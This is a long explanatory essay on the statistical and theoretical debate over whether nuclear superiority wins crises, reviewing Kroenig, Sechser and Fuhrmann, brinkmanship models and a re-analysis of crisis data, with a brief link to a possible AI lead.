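# Does nuclear superiority win crises? The quantitative evidence and what it implies for an AI lead

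## What counts as a nuclear crisis, a compellent threat and nuclear superiority

States with nuclear weapons have confronted one another in crises since the early Cold War, and some have also used military threats to demand concessions from states without them. Political scientists disagree about how much the weapons help. The January 2013 issue of *International Organization* carried two statistical articles on the question. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win crises between nuclear powers. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear states succeeded no more often than those from other states.

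Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev observe in *Survivability Not Superiority* that the two articles revived an old debate. The debate has not been settled since. The historian Gavin argued in *What new academic research can teach us about nuclear weapons* (2014) that neither article came close to proving its claim and that statistics were the wrong tool for the questions asked. Logan still described the statistical results as conflicting in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* (2022).

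The two findings may not conflict. Whether they do depends largely on what the articles counted as a nuclear crisis, a compellent threat and nuclear superiority.

### Deterrence and compellence

A deterrent threat aims to stop an adversary from changing the status quo. The Western garrison in West Berlin posed such a threat for decades. It was far too small to defeat the Soviet army, but an attack on it would probably have started a much larger war. A compellent threat aims to make an adversary give something up or change what it is doing. President Kennedy made one in October 1962, when he demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba while the United States assembled an invasion force.

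The word "compellent" comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he wrote that compellent threats differ from deterrent ones in timing and in who has to act first. If I park my car across your road, you decide whether we collide. To make me move, you have to drive at me so fast that you can no longer stop and only I can prevent the crash, which is harder to arrange. The deterring side sets up its threat and then waits, preferably forever. The compelling side has to act and set a deadline, because otherwise the target can keep putting off compliance. The deadline must also leave the target enough time to comply.

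Schelling saw two further difficulties with compellent threats. "Go back" doesn't specify how far, whereas "stop where you are" is clear. The target also needs some assurance that giving way will end the matter. A deterring state confirms that assurance every day it doesn't attack, but a compelling state has to promise that it won't demand a second concession, and it usually has little evidence to offer except its past conduct.

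This matters for nuclear weapons because compellence often works by hurting the target until it acts, and the side applying the pressure must be able to endure it too. Schelling gave a non-nuclear example of pressure that met this condition. In June 1945 French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied policy. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew, and they did. The pressure built up slowly and gave the French nothing to fight back against. A very large bomb is poorly suited to this kind of pressure. If someone threatens to throw one unless another person moves, Schelling wrote, "the threat is not believable until the bomb is actually thrown", and by then the harm is done.

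Real episodes are not always clearly deterrent or compellent. The American blockade of Cuba was meant to keep further weapons out, but it came with a demand that the Soviet Union remove the weapons already on the island. It is also debatable which side was defending the status quo. American officials thought the missiles had upset it, but a Soviet official could reply that the missiles were already in place and Washington was demanding a change. Anyone who compiles a dataset has to decide how to classify such cases.

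### Crises, arsenals and resolve

In this literature, a nuclear crisis is an international crisis in which both sides have nuclear weapons, even if no one mentions the weapons or comes close to using them. Examples include the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Most studies take their cases from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset, which counts an event as a crisis when a government's leaders see a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a raised chance of fighting.

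Nuclear superiority is an advantage over an opponent in nuclear forces. Kroenig (2013), in a summary of his article for the political science blog *Duck of Minerva*, defined it as an advantage in the size of the arsenal, and most studies follow him in counting warheads. The United States had superiority over the Soviet Union in 1962 by any such count. A state has a nuclear monopoly in a dispute when it has nuclear weapons and its opponent has none. Monopolies in this sense still occurred after the Soviet Union got the bomb, as when Britain fought Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982.

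A state has a secure second strike if its forces can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate with devastating effect. States usually rely on missile submarines for this, which the United States first sent on patrol in 1960. Damage limitation means trying to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do, by destroying them first, intercepting them or protecting the population. The Soviet Union attempted this in the 1960s by placing interceptor missiles around Moscow.

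These last two ideas explain why researchers disagree about how to measure superiority. A state can have five times as many warheads as its opponent and still lose its main cities if the opponent has a secure second strike. Logan asks whether superiority still brings any benefit once a state can already retaliate. The answer may depend on whether the larger arsenal gives its owner real damage limitation or only adds to the destruction on the other side.

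Resolve is the greatest risk of nuclear war that a state will accept rather than give in. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba while Kennedy was still prepared to keep up the pressure, so one would say that the risk had reached the Soviet limit but not the American one. However, a scholar who infers resolve from who backed down cannot then use it to explain who backed down. Because nobody can observe resolve directly, researchers use measurable proxies, such as how near the crisis was to each state's territory.

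### Winning a crisis and succeeding with a threat

Kroenig's outcome is victory in a crisis. ICB records for each participant whether it achieved its basic goals, and a government whose goal is to keep things as they are achieves it if nothing changes. Sechser and Fuhrmann's outcome is compliance with a demand. They use the Militarized Compellent Threats data (MCT), a catalogue of 210 demands backed by threats of force, and a threat succeeds there if the target does what it was told to do. (Truman's message to de Gaulle would not count, because he threatened to stop supplies and not to use force.)

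In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States made a successful compellent threat and also won the crisis. In other crises, a state came out ahead without compelling its opponent. In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. They stayed, and he let the deadline pass. The Soviet compellent threat failed, and the Western powers kept what they wanted without compelling the Soviet Union to do anything. In October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States put its forces on a worldwide alert to dissuade the Soviet Union from sending troops to Egypt. No Soviet troops went. A crisis dataset can count that as an American success, but a catalogue of compellent threats leaves it out because the United States was trying to prevent a move, not reverse one.

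The articles also differ in whom they compare with whom.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | A nuclear state facing another nuclear state in a crisis | A demand backed by a threat of force |
| Number | 52 | More than 200 |
| Comparison | The side with more warheads against the side with fewer | Nuclear states making threats against non-nuclear states making threats |
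| Success | Winning the crisis | The target complies |

Both findings could therefore be right. *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, suggests one way. Nuclear weapons may be poor tools of coercion in general, because threats to use them are hard to make credible, while superiority still matters in crises between two nuclear powers, where the risk of nuclear use is present from the start. Another possibility is that superior states win mostly by deterring, and that the MCT data leave out such successes. Neither explanation shows that either finding is correct.

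### What statistics can do with a few dozen cases

Both articles rest on regression. The analyst makes a table with one row per case and columns for the outcome and for whatever might explain it: which side had more warheads, whose conventional forces were stronger, how much was at stake. A computer then finds the weights on those columns that best reproduce the outcomes. When the outcome is a yes or a no, a common form is

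Pr(win) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × superiority + c × conventional strength + …))

which turns any weighted sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If b comes out above zero, superior states won more often than otherwise similar states did.

"Otherwise similar" refers to the control variables, the additional columns that the analyst includes to avoid attributing the effects of other factors to superiority. A state with many warheads often has a large army and a large economy too, and these might be why it won the crisis. Kroenig, for instance, controls for conventional military capabilities. A control helps only to the extent that it varies separately from superiority. If every state with more warheads also had the larger economy, no regression could separate their effects.

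Suppose, as an invented example, that there have been twenty confrontations, each with one winner, and that the superior side won fourteen. If superiority made no difference, each confrontation would be a coin toss, and a split at least as lopsided as fourteen to six would occur about 11.5 percent of the time. The p-value is this probability, 0.115, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. The 95 percent confidence interval is the range of true win rates reasonably compatible with the data, calculated by a procedure that would capture the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated studies. Here it runs from about 46 percent to 88 percent, so the superior side may have anything from almost no advantage to a very large one.

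Failing to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none, unless the confidence interval is narrow. This matters especially for Sechser and Fuhrmann's result, because "no more likely to succeed" can mean either that the effect is close to zero or that the data are insufficient to show whether there is one.

With a few dozen cases, a disagreement between historians about who won a single crisis can also change whether a result is statistically significant. If one of the six losses were recoded as a win, giving the superior side fifteen wins, the p-value would fall to 0.04, below the usual 0.05 threshold. If one of the wins were recoded as a loss instead, the p-value would rise to 0.26.

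Counting the same crisis more than once is a subtler problem. Two opposed states in one crisis form a pair, and many studies enter each pair twice, once from each side's viewpoint, which gives two directed pairs. Kroenig's fifty-two observations are directed pairs, so they describe twenty-six confrontations. Entered the same way, the twenty confrontations in the invented example would become forty rows, of which twenty-eight fit the claim that superiority wins. An analyst who treated the forty rows as independent would get a p-value of about 0.017 instead of 0.115, even though the second row for each confrontation adds no information, since one side's victory already implies the other's defeat.

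Crises with several participants make this problem worse. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, three nuclear-armed Western powers faced the Soviet Union, which produces three pairs, or six directed pairs, from what was largely one decision in Moscow. Researchers can treat rows from the same crisis as a cluster, which usually widens the confidence interval. This correction is unreliable when there are few clusters, so it reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

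### The American–Soviet balance

Most of the variation in superiority comes from two countries. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculate that states have built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, and that the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia built about 97 percent of them.

The United States had a nuclear monopoly until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but for much of that time its arsenal was small. Gartner's series in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6 weapons in 1945, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. (Vaynman and Williams (2005) give a rounder figure of 200 for 1949.) By 1953, both countries had hydrogen bombs, which were roughly a thousand times as powerful as the earlier fission bombs (Vaynman and Williams 2005).

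The United States then had large nuclear superiority for many years, until the mid-1960s. During the Cuban crisis it had about seven or eight warheads for each Soviet one. The American total then peaked and began to fall while the Soviet total kept growing, and by 1978 the Soviet Union had more warheads.

The date of the change depends on the measure. In 1978 the United States still had more strategic warheads, meaning those on missiles and bombers that could reach the other country's homeland. *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (National Academies, 1997) notes that total Soviet megatonnage, the combined explosive power of the arsenal, was considerably higher than the American total in the latter part of the Cold War. A bigger problem for the statistics is that the United States was the superior side in every American–Soviet crisis from 1949 until the late 1970s. Those crises therefore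 can't separate the effect of having more warheads from the effect of other American advantages, such as its alliances, navy and economy.

Interest in these questions has grown again for reasons outside academia. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) point to the war in Ukraine and a possible crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. They think both camps have drawn unwarranted conclusions. Some people also expect that a lead in artificial intelligence could give one state a military edge comparable to the American one of the 1950s, or larger. The nuclear record is the closest thing we have to evidence of what such an edge would achieve.

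## Theories of why a larger arsenal should or should not win a crisis

No government is likely to start a nuclear war on purpose against an opponent that could destroy it in return. Theories of nuclear coercion therefore have to explain how a threat that would be suicidal to carry out could influence an opponent. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*, a chapter of Powell's 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory*, describes how such a threat can work even under mutual assured destruction (MAD), when both sides have a secure second strike. The state takes steps that make an unintended war more likely, rather than threatening to launch its missiles, and hopes that the opponent will find the danger unbearable first.

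### The brinkmanship game

Two states are in a dispute, and one of them moves first. It can submit, which ends the crisis, or escalate, for example by putting bombers on alert or stopping the other side's ships. Each escalation raises the chance of accidental war, because a radar operator may misread a signal or a local commander may fire without orders. If no accident happens, the other state faces the same choice, but its next step will be more dangerous than the last. Neither state ever chooses nuclear war, so the crisis ends when one side submits or an accident starts the war.

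A government considering one more step has three payoffs to compare: w if it wins, s if it submits and d if disaster happens. Suppose it is sure that the opponent will submit after this step. If the step carries a probability p of disaster, escalating is worth (1 − p)w + pd on average, and submitting is worth s. Resolve, written R, is the value of p that makes the two equal:

(1 − R)w + Rd = s, which gives R = (w − s)/(w − d)

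The numerator is what the state has at stake, and the denominator is how much worse disaster is than victory. R is the most risk a state should accept, and a government that doubts whether the opponent will submit should accept less.

In an invented example, a state's payoffs are 10 for winning, −10 for submitting and −1,000 for a disastrous war. The state tolerates a risk of war of up to 20/1,010, or 2.0 percent. If nuclear superiority halves its loss in a war to −500, it tolerates up to 3.9 percent. It tolerates the same risk if the loss stays at −1,000 but the stakes double, to 20 for winning and −20 for submitting.

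The match is exact because 20/510 and 40/1,020 are the same fraction. When disaster is far worse than anything in dispute, R is roughly the stakes divided by the loss, so doubling a state's stakes has about the same effect as halving its loss. Anyone who finds that superior states win crises therefore has to check that those states didn't simply have more at stake.

Now suppose a state with a resolve of 3.9 percent faces one with a resolve of 2.0 percent (1.98 before rounding). The steps carry risks of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 percent, and the more resolved state moves first. Its opponent would have to take the 2.0 percent step, which is just over its limit. The more resolved state knows this, so it will take the 1.5 percent step if the crisis gets that far. The less resolved state can predict this, so it has no reason to take the 1.0 percent step only to submit later. It gives in after the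 first move, and it would have stayed out of the crisis if it could have foreseen this.

Real crises go further because governments don't know each other's resolve. Each may hold on in the hope that the other is about to stop, and the more resolved government may submit because it overestimates its opponent's resolve. So higher resolve improves a state's odds but doesn't guarantee that it wins. McDermott, in *International Security*, also traces part of the leverage in brinkmanship to differences between leaders in risk tolerance and emotional self-control, so two governments with identical payoffs could stop at different points.

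### How superiority enters the formula

Standard accounts of brinkmanship gave the balance of forces almost no role. Kroenig kept the game but changed one quantity, the payoff from disaster (d). In his theory, the state with the larger arsenal expects to lose less in a nuclear war, so its d is less bad and its resolve (R) is higher. He developed the argument in a 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, using a game of chicken between cars of different sizes. In his view, the driver of the smaller car is more likely to give way, although a collision would be a disaster for either driver.

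Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*, debated Kroenig's book, and Kroenig replied. Pegahi, one of the critics, asked why the driver of the larger car would risk death more readily just because her repair bill would be smaller. This is a good objection if a crash is certain to kill both drivers, but it loses most of its force if the larger car gives its driver some chance of survival. Much of the dispute is about whether a larger arsenal gives a country that chance.

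Kroenig's step holds only if the extra warheads limit damage to their owner by destroying enemy weapons first. A larger arsenal can also help its owner by making war worse for the opponent. If the opponent's d falls from −1,000 to −2,000, the risk it tolerates falls from 2.0 to 1.0 percent, which gives the superior state an edge even though it is no safer than before. A warhead count doesn't distinguish between these two effects.

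It is also unclear how to measure the loss. Pegahi imagined a war in which a country of one billion people would suffer 34 million casualties and a country of 100 million would suffer 33 million. Kroenig's method compares absolute numbers, so it counts the smaller country as superior. Comparing proportions would make the larger country superior, because it would lose about 3 percent of its people while the smaller country would lose a third.

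Higher resolve can also endanger the state that has it. Glaser, another reviewer, cited a 2003 article in which Powell modelled a less vulnerable United States. Lower vulnerability improved the country's expected bargaining outcomes but also led it to press harder in crises, which could make a nuclear attack on it more likely.

### Whether more destruction makes a difference

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard objection in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979), arguing that once each side can destroy the other's society, having more weapons brings no political advantage. In the formula, d stops getting worse beyond that point, so if 300 warheads would destroy a country, its d is about −1,000 whether 300 or 3,000 arrive. Each state's resolve then depends only on its stakes. Both governments can see this, so neither can expect a larger arsenal to intimidate the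 other.

In the roundtable, Glaser accepted that the first few warheads matter a great deal, since one explosion is far worse than none and ten are far worse than one. He therefore expected American superiority to help in a crisis with North Korea. But after tens of explosions on major cities and transport hubs, and certainly after hundreds, he thought any apparent differences in damage were probably illusory. Estimates that count only prompt blast deaths leave out fire, fallout and the possibility that a modern economy would collapse without its ports, power and communications. If it did collapse, a still larger attack would add little damage. Even if more people survived the smaller attack, Glaser doubted that leaders facing destruction on either scale would see the difference as a bargaining advantage.

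He also denied that Kroenig's theory was new, arguing that ordinary bargaining theory already implies that both power and interests affect outcomes, and that MAD is an extreme case in which neither side can gain power by adding weapons. Kroenig replied that nobody had worked this out for brinkmanship, where neither side has the option of deliberately going to war.

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, gave an older answer to the objection in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He argued that the possible results of a nuclear war were "tragic but distinguishable", and listed outcomes ranging from two million American dead to 160 million, with recovery taking longer at each level. If a government cares about the difference between those outcomes, its d is less bad when it can move from a worse one to a less severe one.

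Kroenig made a similar argument. He asked why leaders would stop caring about millions of additional lives at some threshold, and why that threshold should be tens or hundreds of warheads. He also noted that in 1979, when by his count the Soviet Union had more than twenty thousand nuclear weapons, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that it was important to target Soviet nuclear forces to limit damage to the United States and its allies.

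Kroenig asked what constant level of risk states are supposed to accept beyond Glaser's threshold, and noted that it can't be zero because both superpowers ran some risk at the height of the Cold War. His question is easier to answer than he suggests. With d fixed at −1,000 and the original stakes, the formula gives 2.0 percent.

His evidence about officials is better. If leaders would really make sacrifices to save lives at these levels of destruction, then d hasn't levelled off completely and superiority must raise resolve, though perhaps not by much. Cutting the loss by a tenth, from 1,000 to 900, lifts the tolerated risk from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Raising the stakes by about a tenth does the same, and no government can estimate an opponent's stakes that accurately. Under MAD, the effect of superiority could therefore be real but too small to decide many crises.

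It is also unclear which pairs of states the objection covers. Kroenig calculated that a Russian retaliatory strike would destroy twelve American cities. Glaser noted that this falls short of the usual standard for assured destruction, but said the calculation understated the damage. If Kroenig's figure is right, the objection might not apply even to the United States and Russia today.

### Seizing the object or punishing cheaply

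Sechser and Fuhrmann instead began by asking what makes a compellent threat work at all. They argued that a threat is more likely to succeed if the challenger can credibly threaten to take the disputed object itself, or if it can carry out its threat without much loss to itself. *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017), a chapter of their later book, illustrates the first kind of threat with a neighbour's dog that has attacked a child. The child's mother tells the owner to get rid of the dog today, or she will do it herself.

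Nuclear weapons help with neither condition. They can destroy a province, but occupying it or freeing hostages takes troops. They can inflict extreme punishment, but using them in a dispute over a border district could ruin the district and turn other governments against the attacker. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats are credible in self-defence, but a challenger's survival is rarely at stake when it demands a concession.

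The sceptics' case depends on how unlikely the target thinks an attack is. If the disputed object is worth 10 to the target and a nuclear strike would mean a loss of 1,000, the target should concede once it puts the chance of a strike above 1 percent. The sceptics' argument holds only if the target's estimate is lower than that, as it surely is in many disputes if the strike would have to be deliberate. In brinkmanship theory, the risk of an accident can push the chance above 1 percent even when a deliberate strike is less likely than that. This argument is weaker when the target has no nuclear weapons, because there is no opposing nuclear force for a false alarm to set off. In *Standoffs* (2017), another chapter of the book, Sechser and Fuhrmann also report that nuclear states don't manipulate risk in the way the theory predicts.

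The resolve formula suggests why superiority might help in crises yet do little for compellent threats. With the original payoffs, the defender tolerates a 2.0 percent risk of war. If the challenger has a fifth of the stakes, with 2 for winning and −2 for submitting, and both sides would lose 1,000 in a war, the challenger tolerates only 0.4 percent. To match the defender, it would have to cut its own loss from 1,000 to 200, which most arsenals could not do against an opponent with a secure second strike. When the stakes are equal, a far smaller advantage is enough to make one side tolerate more risk than the other.

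### Military power in a limited war

The simple brinkmanship game also leaves out military power, since players can raise the risk of disaster but can't change who would win a conventional fight. Real escalation usually involves ships and troops, which affect both. In a 2012 lecture, summarised in the Saltzman Institute's *Nuclear Brinkmanship and Military Power* (2012), Powell called this a trade-off between power and risk. More force makes a state more likely to prevail if events stay under control, but it also makes events more likely to go out of control.

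Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) built the trade-off into the model. Peter Schram outlines the moves in the appendix to *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025). The challenger chooses how much force to bring, which sets its probability p of winning if the war stays conventional. The defender sees this and chooses r(p), the probability that the war turns nuclear, for example by raising the alert level of its nuclear forces.

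A simplified version of the model, without the defender's move, shows how the trade-off affects the challenger. Suppose the challenger gains 10 from winning a contained war, loses 10 if beaten and loses 1,000 in a nuclear war. Suppose also that the nuclear risk is kp², where p is the challenger's chance of winning, so that each addition of force is more dangerous than the last. With k = 0.02, its best choice is enough force for about a 50 percent chance of winning, at a nuclear risk of 0.5 percent. With k = 0.04, the trade-off is steeper, so the challenger brings only enough force for a 25 percent chance, and the nuclear risk falls to about 0.25 percent.

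In Powell's full model, the challenger also brings less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A less stable strategic balance, meaning a sharper trade-off, makes large conflicts less likely and small ones more likely, a general pattern that scholars call the stability–instability paradox. A weaker state therefore has a reason to adopt a dangerous nuclear posture, since the danger can hold back a stronger army that the state couldn't stop by fighting.

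Schram objects to two of Powell's assumptions. The first is that the challenger knows how dangerous the defender has made its forces. A defender may claim to have made them more dangerous when it hasn't, and the challenger can't easily check. The second is that the defender can change the nuclear risk without changing the conventional balance. In West Berlin, troops placed as a tripwire also slightly improved the chances of holding the city.

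In his own model, Schram (2025) ties the risk to how long the fighting lasts. Evenly matched armies fight longer, which leaves more time for accidents. If p is now the defender's chance of winning, the probability that the war ends in a nuclear exchange is

np(1 − p) / (α + np(1 − p))

where n measures how accident-prone the conflict is and α how quickly conventional wars end. With the values Schram uses in one of his illustrations (n = 0.04 and α = 0.1), an even fight has about a 9 percent chance of going nuclear. If the defender has a 90 percent chance of winning, the figure is about 3.5 percent. More force can therefore be the safer choice, whereas in Powell's model it always adds risk.

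Schram thinks this explains why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 decisively and why India acted quickly in Kashmir in 2019, while Powell's model explains Indian restraint at Kargil. The Hungarian case is only suggestive, since a government that expected no Western intervention might have done the same. Schram lists larger arsenals among the things that raise n, and a higher n makes war worse for both sides.

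Both models attribute much of the leverage to conventional forces. *Threading the Needle* (2025) goes further and argues that conventional threats against a nuclear-armed opponent can succeed only if the challenger has a limited option that can work without crossing the escalation thresholds it wants to respect. A state with more warheads may win because it also has such options.

### What evidence could contradict each theory

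| Theory | What it predicts | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority raises resolve (Kroenig) | At similar stakes, the side with more warheads wins more often, and more so as the gap grows | Superior and inferior states win equally often at similar stakes |
| Extra destruction stops mattering (Jervis, Glaser) | Superiority helps against small arsenals; under MAD the side with more at stake wins | Superior states keep winning more often under MAD, at similar stakes |
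| Seize or punish cheaply (Sechser and Fuhrmann) | Compellent threats succeed when the challenger could take the object or punish at little cost; nuclear weapons add nothing | Nuclear states' threats succeed more often than those of states with similar conventional forces |
| Power–risk trade-off (Powell) | Challengers use less force against defenders who are probably more resolved | Challengers use more force against such defenders |
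| Short wars are safer (Schram) | Nuclear-armed states sometimes use more force in order to finish quickly | They hold back even where overwhelming force would end the fighting sooner |

*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes four models of nuclear crises, including brinkmanship, and argues that each applies in different circumstances. This could explain why some studies find that nuclear weapons have a large effect and others find none, since each study would be averaging over a different mix of crises. Researchers can test the argument only if they can tell which model applies to a crisis before they know how it ended.

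Fewer cases can distinguish these theories than the table suggests. A crisis between the United States and North Korea can't, because Kroenig and Glaser both expect superiority to help there. Crises under MAD could distinguish them, but Glaser argued that the serious American–Soviet crises came before MAD was clearly established, which happened sometime between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Kroenig agreed that there are few crises from the height of the Cold War. Also, if everyone could see in advance that superiority would decide a dispute, the weaker side would usually have avoided the crisis, so any list of actual crises may miss some of superiority's effect.

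## Statistics of crises between nuclear powers

The main statistical test of whether superiority helps in crises is still Kroenig's 2013 article. He searched the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset for crises between 1945 and 2001 with nuclear-armed states on opposite sides, and found twenty. They include the Cuban missile crisis, the confrontations over Berlin, and smaller episodes such as the 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos in Cuba. Superior states did much better in these crises than inferior ones. The strength of this evidence depends on how many separate events it rests on and whether all twenty crises belong on the list.

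### From twenty crises to fifty-two rows

Crises between nuclear powers make up a small part of the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset. The current release, *Version 16*, covers 512 crises and 1,131 crisis actors from 1918 to 2021. Kroenig used an earlier release that ended in 2001. The project still revises its scores for older crises, so a study that used the same rules today could start from slightly different data.

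The twenty crises produce 26 pairs because some involved more than two nuclear powers. Each pair has two rows, one for each state, for a total of 52. ICB's own file of pairs lists the two states together, without a direction.

A state counts as a winner if it achieved its basic goals and as a loser if it ended with a compromise, a stalemate or a defeat, so both sides can lose. For example, the 1990 crisis between India and Pakistan over Kashmir cooled after Robert Gates, then the American deputy national security adviser, visited the region and urged restraint. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) dataset gives neither side an outright win, so both would count as losers.

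Kroenig measured superiority in two ways. The first is whether a state had more warheads than its opponent. The second is the state's share of the two sides' combined warheads. In 1962 the United States had eight warheads for each Soviet one, so its share was 0.89 and the Soviet Union's was 0.11. Under the first measure, that gap counts the same as a lead of a few percent.

### What Kroenig found

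The superior side won in 14 of 26 observations (54 percent), and the inferior side won in 4 of 26 (15 percent). Superior states therefore won far more often, but still failed to get what they wanted almost half the time.

Kroenig then used regression to test whether something other than warheads could explain the gap. In the fitted equation, a superior state has a 64 percent chance of victory (confidence interval 37 to 85 percent), and an inferior state has a 6 percent chance (1 to 16 percent). These predictions come from running the equation twice, once with superiority and once without, while holding the other variables fixed. They describe a hypothetical state and are more extreme than the raw percentages.

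That difference matters for a claim in Kroenig's 2018 book. Its statistical chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, again uses 52 directed pairs and reports that superior states are over ten times more likely to achieve their basic goals. The predictions in the 2013 article give a similar ratio (64 divided by 6, or a little under 11), but the raw counts give only 3.5 (14 divided by 4). The tenfold estimate is also very imprecise. Dividing the low end of the superior states' interval by the high end of the inferior states' interval gives about 2, and dividing the high end by the low end gives 85. This range somewhat exaggerates the uncertainty, because both predictions come from one equation and their errors are related. "Several times more likely" is about as strong a claim as the data support.

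States also did better in crises closer to home. Kroenig used distance as a proxy for stakes and described the result as some support for the idea that stakes shape outcomes, which fits the brinkmanship formula. But distance is a crude measure of stakes. Berlin was far from Washington, yet American leaders ran serious risks over it because they thought their promises to every other ally depended on it. If distance captures only part of the stakes, the estimated effect of superiority may include some of the effect of the rest. The estimate could also be too low, because several Cold War crises took place nearer to the Soviet Union than to the United States. The Soviet Union may also have had more at stake in them, which would have put the United States at a disadvantage despite its nuclear superiority.

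The balance of conventional forces made no clear difference. This is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because 52 rows with 18 victories are too few to detect a modest effect. A country's overall military capability can also differ a lot from its strength where the crisis takes place. In October 1962 the Soviet army was formidable in central Europe, but the Soviet Union had no way of defending Cuba with conventional forces if the United States invaded.

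Kroenig also included whether a state had a secure second strike, the variable his critics care about most, but the result for it changed from one version of the model to another. Jervis and Glaser expect superiority to stop helping under MAD. Testing this would mean comparing the value of superiority in crises with and without mutual second strikes, which would divide the 26 confrontations into still smaller groups.

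A dataset with 18 victories can't support many explanatory variables. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten cases of the rarer outcome for each variable, which would allow one or two here. Statisticians dispute the exact number, but a model with many more variables can fit chance patterns in the data, and its coefficients may change a lot when the analyst adds or removes a variable.

### Twenty-six confrontations, sixteen with a single winner

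The two rows for each pair are nearly mirror images, so counting 52 rows overstates the number of separate confrontations. Kroenig lists the states and outcomes for each crisis, so the paired rows can be combined. The counts and tests below come from that list and don't appear in his article.

| Who achieved their basic goals | Pairs | Share of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the superior side | 13 | 50% |
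| Only the inferior side | 3 | 12% |
| Both | 1 | 4% |
| Neither | 9 | 35% |

Only the sixteen pairs with exactly one winner can show which side tends to win. If each were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would have a probability of about 0.02. Kroenig reported a p-value of 0.004 for the difference between 14 of 26 and 4 of 26. A standard chi-squared test that treats all 52 rows as independent gives the same figure, so the double counting reduces the p-value to about a fifth of what it should be.

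The result holds after this correction. In crises where one side won and the other didn't, the superior side won 81 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 54 to 96 percent. Scoring compromises as losses matters less here than for the raw percentages, because this comparison excludes compromises in which neither side reached its basic goals.

The coin-toss calculation still treats pairs from the same crisis as separate events, and they often aren't. In 1961 East Germany built the Berlin Wall with Soviet backing. *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (Carnegie Endowment, 2023), political scientist Lauren Sukin's account of her work with Abby Fanlo, says ICB codes the crisis as a Soviet victory because the Soviet Union succeeded in dividing the city. The Soviet arsenal was larger than the British and French ones but smaller than the American one, so this one success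 counts as two victories for a superior side and one for an inferior side.

There are six more pairs than crises, so the sixteen pairs with a single winner must come from at least ten different crises. If they came from only ten, and these split eight to two, about the same proportion, the p-value would be 0.11. The right p-value for the evidence as a whole is probably between 0.02 and 0.11. Even that range assumes that different crises are independent, but half of the 26 pairs are American–Soviet, and Khrushchev was the Soviet leader during Suez, both Berlin crises and the Cuban crisis. What he learned in one presumably affected what he did in the next.

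The French pair raises a further problem. In the 2019 roundtable by Goldgeier and colleagues, Rachel Whitlark pointed out that Kroenig includes France among the nuclear states from 1960, although it had no operational warheads until 1964. Kroenig answered that he counts every country as nuclear from its first test, even if its arsenal that year was zero. Under this rule, one of the 26 nuclear confrontations in his data involved a state that had no nuclear weapon to use. Whitlark thought the choice was unlikely to change the overall findings, and removing one pair that supports superiority leaves a split of 12 to 3 and a p-value of 0.035.

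Changes to two pairs matter more.

| Change to the outcomes | Superior wins : inferior wins | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 : 3 | 0.021 |
| One superior victory becomes a stalemate | 12 : 3 | 0.035 |
| Two superior victories become stalemates | 11 : 3 | 0.057 |
| One superior victory becomes an inferior victory | 12 : 4 | 0.077 |
| One inferior victory becomes a stalemate | 13 : 2 | 0.007 |
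| One inferior victory becomes a superior victory | 14 : 2 | 0.004 |

The table shows that the scoring of two pairs can determine whether the result is significant at the 0.05 level. Different scores are plausible. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, Kroenig's own scores for the Korean War and the Sino-Soviet border clash of 1969 differ from ICB's. The 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, though, and a p-value of 0.057 is still some evidence.

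### The American–Soviet crises

Comparing the United States with itself across its crises with the Soviet Union avoids some of these problems. Comparing it with Pakistan, for example, mixes the effect of warheads with the effects of every other difference between the two countries. The United States and the Soviet Union remained broadly the same rivals from the 1940s to the 1980s, while the lead in warheads passed from one to the other. In Kroenig's data, the United States won 6 of the 10 American–Soviet crises in which it had more warheads and none of the 3 in which it had fewer.

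This is weak evidence because there were only thirteen crises. If the six American victories had fallen among them at random, all six would have been in the first ten about 12 percent of the time.

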